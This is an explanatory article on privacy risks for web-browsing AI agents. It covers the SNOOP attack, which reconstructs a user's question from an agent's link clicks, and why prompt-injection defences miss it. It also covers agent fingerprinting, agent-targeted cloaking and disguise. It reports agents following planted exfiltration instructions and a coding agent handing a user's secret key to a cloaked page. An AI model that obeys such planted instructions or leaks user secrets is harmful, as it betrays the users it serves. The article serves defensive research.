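A VPN stops the internet provider from seeing which websites the booking assistant visits, but each site's owner can still see which links the assistant opens and can often tell that it is an agent. Hiding the assistant's choices requires different methods from hiding its identity, and a method that hides one may expose the other.

### How much one click reveals

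Suppose a page on back pain links to *k* = 4 articles, about sport, office work, old age and pregnancy. The assistant's choice among them can carry up to log₂ *k* = 2 bits.

Agents sometimes open the wrong link, so the real figure is lower. Let *a* be the chance that the owner infers the right need from a click. If all the needs are equally likely and mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, a standard formula from information theory gives:

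bits per click = log₂ *k* + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))

In controlled trials with four distinct options, Liang and colleagues inferred the right one from 93.8% of clicks, or about 1.6 bits per click. With 16 options, a click could carry up to 4 bits, but accuracy fell to 50%, so it carried only about 1 bit. Accuracy was lower still when the options overlapped in meaning. An observer therefore learns more from several short lists than from one long one.

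Of five other signals tested, whether the agent opened an optional link at all was nearly as reliable as its choice of link (89.6%), while the order of its requests (67.9%) and their timing (58.6%) were much less reliable.

### Reconstructing a question from clicks

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues presented SNOOP, an attack that combines many such choices. The attacker runs a website and gets it linked from a page the agent visits. At the start, the attacker knows neither the user's question nor the subject of that page. The attacker's site offers broad topics, then narrower ones within whichever topic the agent opened, and it keeps a record of earlier choices if the agent leaves and comes back. A language model then uses these choices to guess the user's question and, after several conversations, to compile a profile of the user.

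The researchers tested SNOOP on four agents, each running on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents answered 500 questions from the StackExchange forums and handled 378 turns of conversation with 26 fictional users. The researchers scored each guess by comparing its concepts with the five main concepts in the real question, and gave half credit for a slightly broader or narrower concept. They scored profiles by comparing the inferred facts with each user's recorded details, such as location, job and interests.

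| Agent | Forum questions that left a usable trail | Concept F1, forum questions | Concept F1, conversations | Profile F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92% | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| OpenHands | 100% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| IterResearch | 97% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Open Deep Research | 88% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Average | 94% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The concept scores leave out questions for which the agent left no usable trail. Counting those questions as zero lowers the average to about 0.84 for forum questions and 0.66 for conversations. The researchers placed their links on about 2,600 pages that agents had opened in preliminary runs. A real attacker would have to get links onto pages that the victim's agent happens to read, so the 94% figure does not estimate how often an ordinary user's agent would be caught.

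Within those limits, there is strong evidence that the clicks themselves reveal the information. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the researchers replaced each real choice with a random one and left the rest of the attack unchanged. F1 on the forum questions fell from 0.81 to 0.10, so the language model was not simply guessing well. The attack's performance also varied by subject, with an F1 of 0.93 for finance and 0.63 for technology.

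A user would probably not notice the attack. The agent's answers covered 87% of the concepts in the forum's accepted answers, compared with 93% without the attack, and they were about 1.3 times as long. The agents followed planted instructions to send out a secret in only 0.38% of attempts, but they kept choosing links that reflected private data.

### Why four existing defences barely helped

Liang and colleagues then repeated the attack against four defences designed for prompt injection and data theft.

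| Defence | How it works | Concept F1, forum questions | Profile F1 | Forum questions that left a usable trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.89 | 0.80 | 94% |
| Spotlighting | Marks page text as untrusted | 0.86 | 0.77 | 89% |
| Firewalls | Filters what enters and leaves the tools | 0.88 | 0.77 | 87% |
| Task Shield | Checks each action against the user's task | 0.88 | 0.77 | 88% |
| Fides | Checks data labels before each action | 0.87 | 0.77 | 92% |

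No defence lowered F1 by more than 0.03. Spotlighting gives the model nothing to ignore because a list of relevant links contains no instructions. The Firewalls defence removes suspicious instructions from incoming text and unnecessary private details from outgoing requests. But a request for one of the attacker's links contains no private details, because only the attacker knows which topic each address stands for. Task Shield allows the clicks because opening a relevant article serves the user's goal.

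The result for Fides fits its published guarantee, which does not cover what an outsider learns from the agent's choice of actions. Liang and colleagues labelled the user's question confidential and checked outgoing actions against the labels, but they do not explain why the check allowed the clicks. A policy that counted every page request as a disclosure would have blocked the clicks, but it would also have stopped the agent from researching anything on the web. GAAP, which checks permissions for both branches of a plan, addresses some leaks of this type, but they did not test it.

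### Fetching everything and choosing in private

Their own defence, Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval (SOR), changes how the agent downloads pages. For the page on back pain, it would work like this:

1. Ordinary software downloads all four articles, whatever the user's task, and stores them on the assistant's side.
2. The assistant picks the pregnancy article from the stored copies. Links inside the copies also lead to stored copies where possible, so this choice sends nothing to the website.
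3. If the assistant later needs a page it has not stored, the software requests that page together with randomly chosen others, in random order.

SOR works in the software that fetches pages, so developers don't have to change the model. The researchers tested it with all four agents and all three models:

| What the attacker reconstructs | Measure | No defence | With SOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in forum questions | Precision | 0.87 | 0.29 |
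| | Recall | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| | F1 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Profile facts | Precision | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| | Recall | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| | F1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The fall in F1 comes entirely from lower precision. The attacker still recovers nearly all the true concepts and facts, but mixed with many false ones. At these averages, for a question with five concepts, the attacker would get a list of about 16 candidates, four or five of them right.

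How well the defence works depends on how much requests still differ between users, so high recall alone does not show that it failed. If the software fetched the same pages for every user, the attacker's list would contain every topic on the site, giving high recall but revealing nothing about anyone. Under SOR, requests do differ, because the user's task determines which pages the assistant reaches first, and each later batch includes a page that the task requires.

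An attacker who knows about SOR could try an intersection attack, like those used against decoy searches. Suppose each false topic appears in half of the assistant's visits, while the real topic appears in all of them. After five visits, only about 1 in 32 false topics would have appeared every time. The software could resist this by keeping the same false topics for each user, much as a fixed persona makes decoy searches harder to filter out.

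The paper reports no test against such an attacker. Its appendices add only a breakdown by subject, in which the original attack did worse on every subject. The 0.39 was therefore measured against an attacker who treats every download as a genuine choice.

SOR also more than quadrupled the number of pages fetched, from 6.5 to 27.9 per forum question and from 5.9 to 26.4 per conversational turn. The model used 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tokens and took about 30% longer to run. Liang and colleagues do not report whether the agents' answers stayed as good.

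The method suits reading better than acting. The assistant can download an article on pregnancy and another on sport, but it cannot book both a prenatal appointment and a standard one to hide which one the user wants. Opening some links triggers an action, such as cancelling a subscription, so the software would need to recognise and avoid them. People do not request every link on a page within seconds, so SOR may make the assistant easier to identify as an agent.

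### How websites recognise agents

Many agents announce themselves. Every browser or agent sends a short description called the user agent with its requests, and the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT, for example, gives its name as ChatGPT-User. A site can also use signs that are harder to change:

- **Network address.** An agent hosted by an AI company often connects from a data centre, while one on the user's computer connects from her home.
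- **Connection set-up.** At the start of an encrypted connection, the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports. The contents and order of this list vary between programs.
- **Browser details.** A script on the page can read the screen size, fonts, number of processor cores and similar details.
- **Behaviour.** The same script can record typing, scrolling and pointer movements.

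In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents, several older automation tools and human visitors to their own test sites. They then trained a classifier to identify each visitor from a single visit.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Connection set-up | 45.4% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser details | 93.1% |
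| All three | 99.3% |

Hosted agents were easiest to recognise because they run in uniform environments. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, always reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Agents on the user's computer share her IP address and often her browser's connection set-up, so only browser details distinguish them from her. All the human visits in this study came from two Linux computers, so accuracy could be lower among the many devices that real visitors use.

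Websites can tell agents apart by their behaviour even when the agents look alike in other ways. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded seven agents and 56 students as they booked a flight, shopped and posted on a forum. The agents' pointers jumped directly to each target. Some agents pasted text, and others typed with a few milliseconds between keystrokes. A classifier using only behaviour identified the visitors with an F1 of 0.999. F1 dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a type of task absent from its training, but adding browser details raised it to at least 0.93.

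*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy with six agents and 30 people, but every visitor went through the same seven pages and all the people used the researchers' laptop. Its result for early recognition may be more useful. The classifier's F1 was above 0.6 after only three requests, so a site could begin treating a visitor as an agent almost immediately, though with a substantial risk of error.

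A site may identify the model behind an agent. An attacker who knows the model can choose an injection that has worked on it before. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out search and shopping tasks through the same browser software. A classifier identified individual models from the type and timing of their actions, with F1 scores from 0.45 to 0.96, while random guessing would score about 0.07. When the researchers changed the browser software, accuracy fell nearly to chance until they trained the classifier on both versions.

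### Pages that only agents see

A site that recognises an agent can show it a different page from the one people see, a practice called cloaking. Dishonest sites have long done this to search engines. A person who clicks on a search result sees the page meant for people, but an agent's user may see only the agent's summary.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, demonstrated the danger on an internal test site. The site showed people ordinary technical documentation, but showed agents a page that required them to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The coding agent Cursor handed over the key with each of the three 2025 models tested (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro), though Zychlinski does not report how many attempts this took. The cloaking needs little skill. In October 2025, The Hacker News described a demonstration by the security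 company SPLX in which a simple check of the user-agent header was enough to feed false content to the crawlers of ChatGPT and Perplexity.

These demonstrations show that cloaking against agents is possible, but not how often it happens. Chen, Chen and Karray measured its frequency in October 2026 on 4,705 of the most popular sites (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). They requested each page under various agents' names and as an ordinary Chrome browser, with everything else the same. Pages also change on their own, for example when an advertisement rotates, so they made several Chrome requests in the same minute or two and counted only differences larger than those between the Chrome versions.

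Requests sent under the name ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on about 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and a different page on 5%. An invented bot with an unknown name also got a different page on 2.9% of sites, so most of the different pages had nothing to do with AI. Only four sites showed AI agents text written for AI systems that people did not receive. Three added documentation or a preface for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, inserted a bank's sponsored text into the pages it showed to agents.

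Hostile cloaking therefore seems rare on popular sites. But Chen and colleagues could imitate an agent's name but not its network address, so they would have missed any site that checks the address before showing a special page. An attacker may also use an obscure site or target only a few agents, so a survey like this would not detect attacks on a particular hospital's patients, for example.

Many more sites try to influence agents openly. About 70 use a public file called llms.txt to ask AI models to describe the site in a certain way, prefer its pages or recommend its products. In the researchers' tests, these requests changed the answers of every model tested, even when the system prompt marked web content as untrusted.

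### Making an agent look like a person

Zychlinski proposes that agents vary their user agent, screen size and other details so that they blend in with human visitors. A site that cannot recognise an agent cannot single it out for a hostile page. Disguise can also help agents get into sites that would otherwise refuse them. Chen and colleagues found that between 61% and 69% of refusals disappeared when the same program claimed to be Chrome, so agents that identify themselves honestly lose access.

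However, changing these details at random can make an agent stand out, because a successful disguise requires all the details to agree with one another. Fayolle and colleagues tested two agents with "stealth" modes, Crawl4AI and BrowserUse. Google's reCAPTCHA, a service that detects bots, let both agents through in their normal modes but blocked both in stealth mode. Crawl4AI's disguise reported a permission setting that real browsers do not use. BrowserUse's stealth mode connected from data-centre addresses with a bad reputation, while its normal hosted version used home connections.

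A disguise that fools a detector may stop working once the detector's owner retrains it. Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between an agent's actions, which made their classifier much less accurate. They then trained a new classifier on delayed actions, and most of the accuracy returned. The new classifier relied more on the agent's actions, such as where it clicked, and less on their timing. Kang and colleagues argue that a full disguise would take a lot of work because the agent's developer would have to imitate human behaviour and rebuild the browser's connection software, but they did not test an agent disguised this way.

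An agent that works inside the user's own browser already looks much like a human visitor because it uses her real software and home IP address. Claude for Chrome, which works this way, passed every anti-bot measure that Fayolle and colleagues tried when they ran it on Sonnet 4.5. But such an agent can also inherit her cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor. The site may then identify the user without detecting the agent, and for the pregnant patient, being identified is worse than having her agent detected.

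A company that runs agents can guard against cloaking without disguising every visit. Chen and colleagues suggest also fetching the page as an ordinary browser would and flagging any text that appears only in the agent's copy. This check would have caught the bank's sponsored text. It would work less well on pages behind a login, or if the site recognised the second request as coming from the same company.

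### The case for signed requests

When agents disguise themselves, a website owner cannot tell a patient's assistant from a program trying stolen passwords. Owners who want to admit the assistant and block the program need a reliable way to distinguish them. Honest agents also need owners to have this ability, so that they can be admitted.

Websites cannot rely on an agent's name alone, because anyone can claim it. With signed requests, the agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one of them. The agent signs part of each request with the private key, which an impostor does not have, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A standard called Web Bot Auth works this way.

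Results for Anthropic's page fetcher suggest that proof of identity would help. When Chen and colleagues used the fetcher's name from their own computers, many sites refused them. They then asked the real fetcher, which connects from addresses Anthropic publishes, to retrieve 180 of the refused pages. It retrieved 77% of them and declined to retrieve another 14%, while the sites blocked only 2%. Most of these sites apparently accept the fetcher but refuse requests that use its name without proof. The test relied on addresses, which small developers usually cannot register and publish as a large company can. Signatures would give them similar proof, though the study did not measure how many sites would accept it.

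Signing is voluntary, so it identifies only honest agents. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that do not take part. They also found that the free bot controls from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, fully blocked only one of the seven agents tested, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. An agent can therefore be worse off for being honest if sites use the signature only to block it. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, one of Cloudflare's checks stopped ChatGPT Agent even though it signs its requests.

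A dishonest site can also use signatures to identify which visitors are agents, which makes cloaking easier. A signature authenticates only the sender of the request, not the page the site returns, so an agent that signs its requests needs the other protections against prompt injection at least as much as a disguised one.

Some of the benefits of identification are possible without an agent identifying itself to every site. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to its operator only after it has caused harm. An authorised investigator places distinctive text where the agent will read it. The company that runs the agent's model then searches its logs for that text within a short period and finds the account responsible. The text is a canary, but it is used to trace an agent rather than to detect a theft, as in the earlier examples.

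The method covers only agents whose models run on an outside company's servers, and it requires that company to log what its customers' agents read, which could include the health record. A longer record of prompts would make agents more accountable, but it would also give intruders more to steal, and the Dragos test found intruders reading prompts at several such companies.

The booking assistant has to give the clinic's site the patient's name and phone number anyway, so disguising itself there would protect little and might get the booking refused. Signing its requests makes more sense. When it reads about back pain on other sites, it could sign as the company's agent and send none of the patient's cookies. Those sites could then identify the company but not the customer, provided that all the company's agents share a key and connect from shared addresses. If each customer's agent had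 its own key, the signature would link all of that customer's visits, much as a cookie does.
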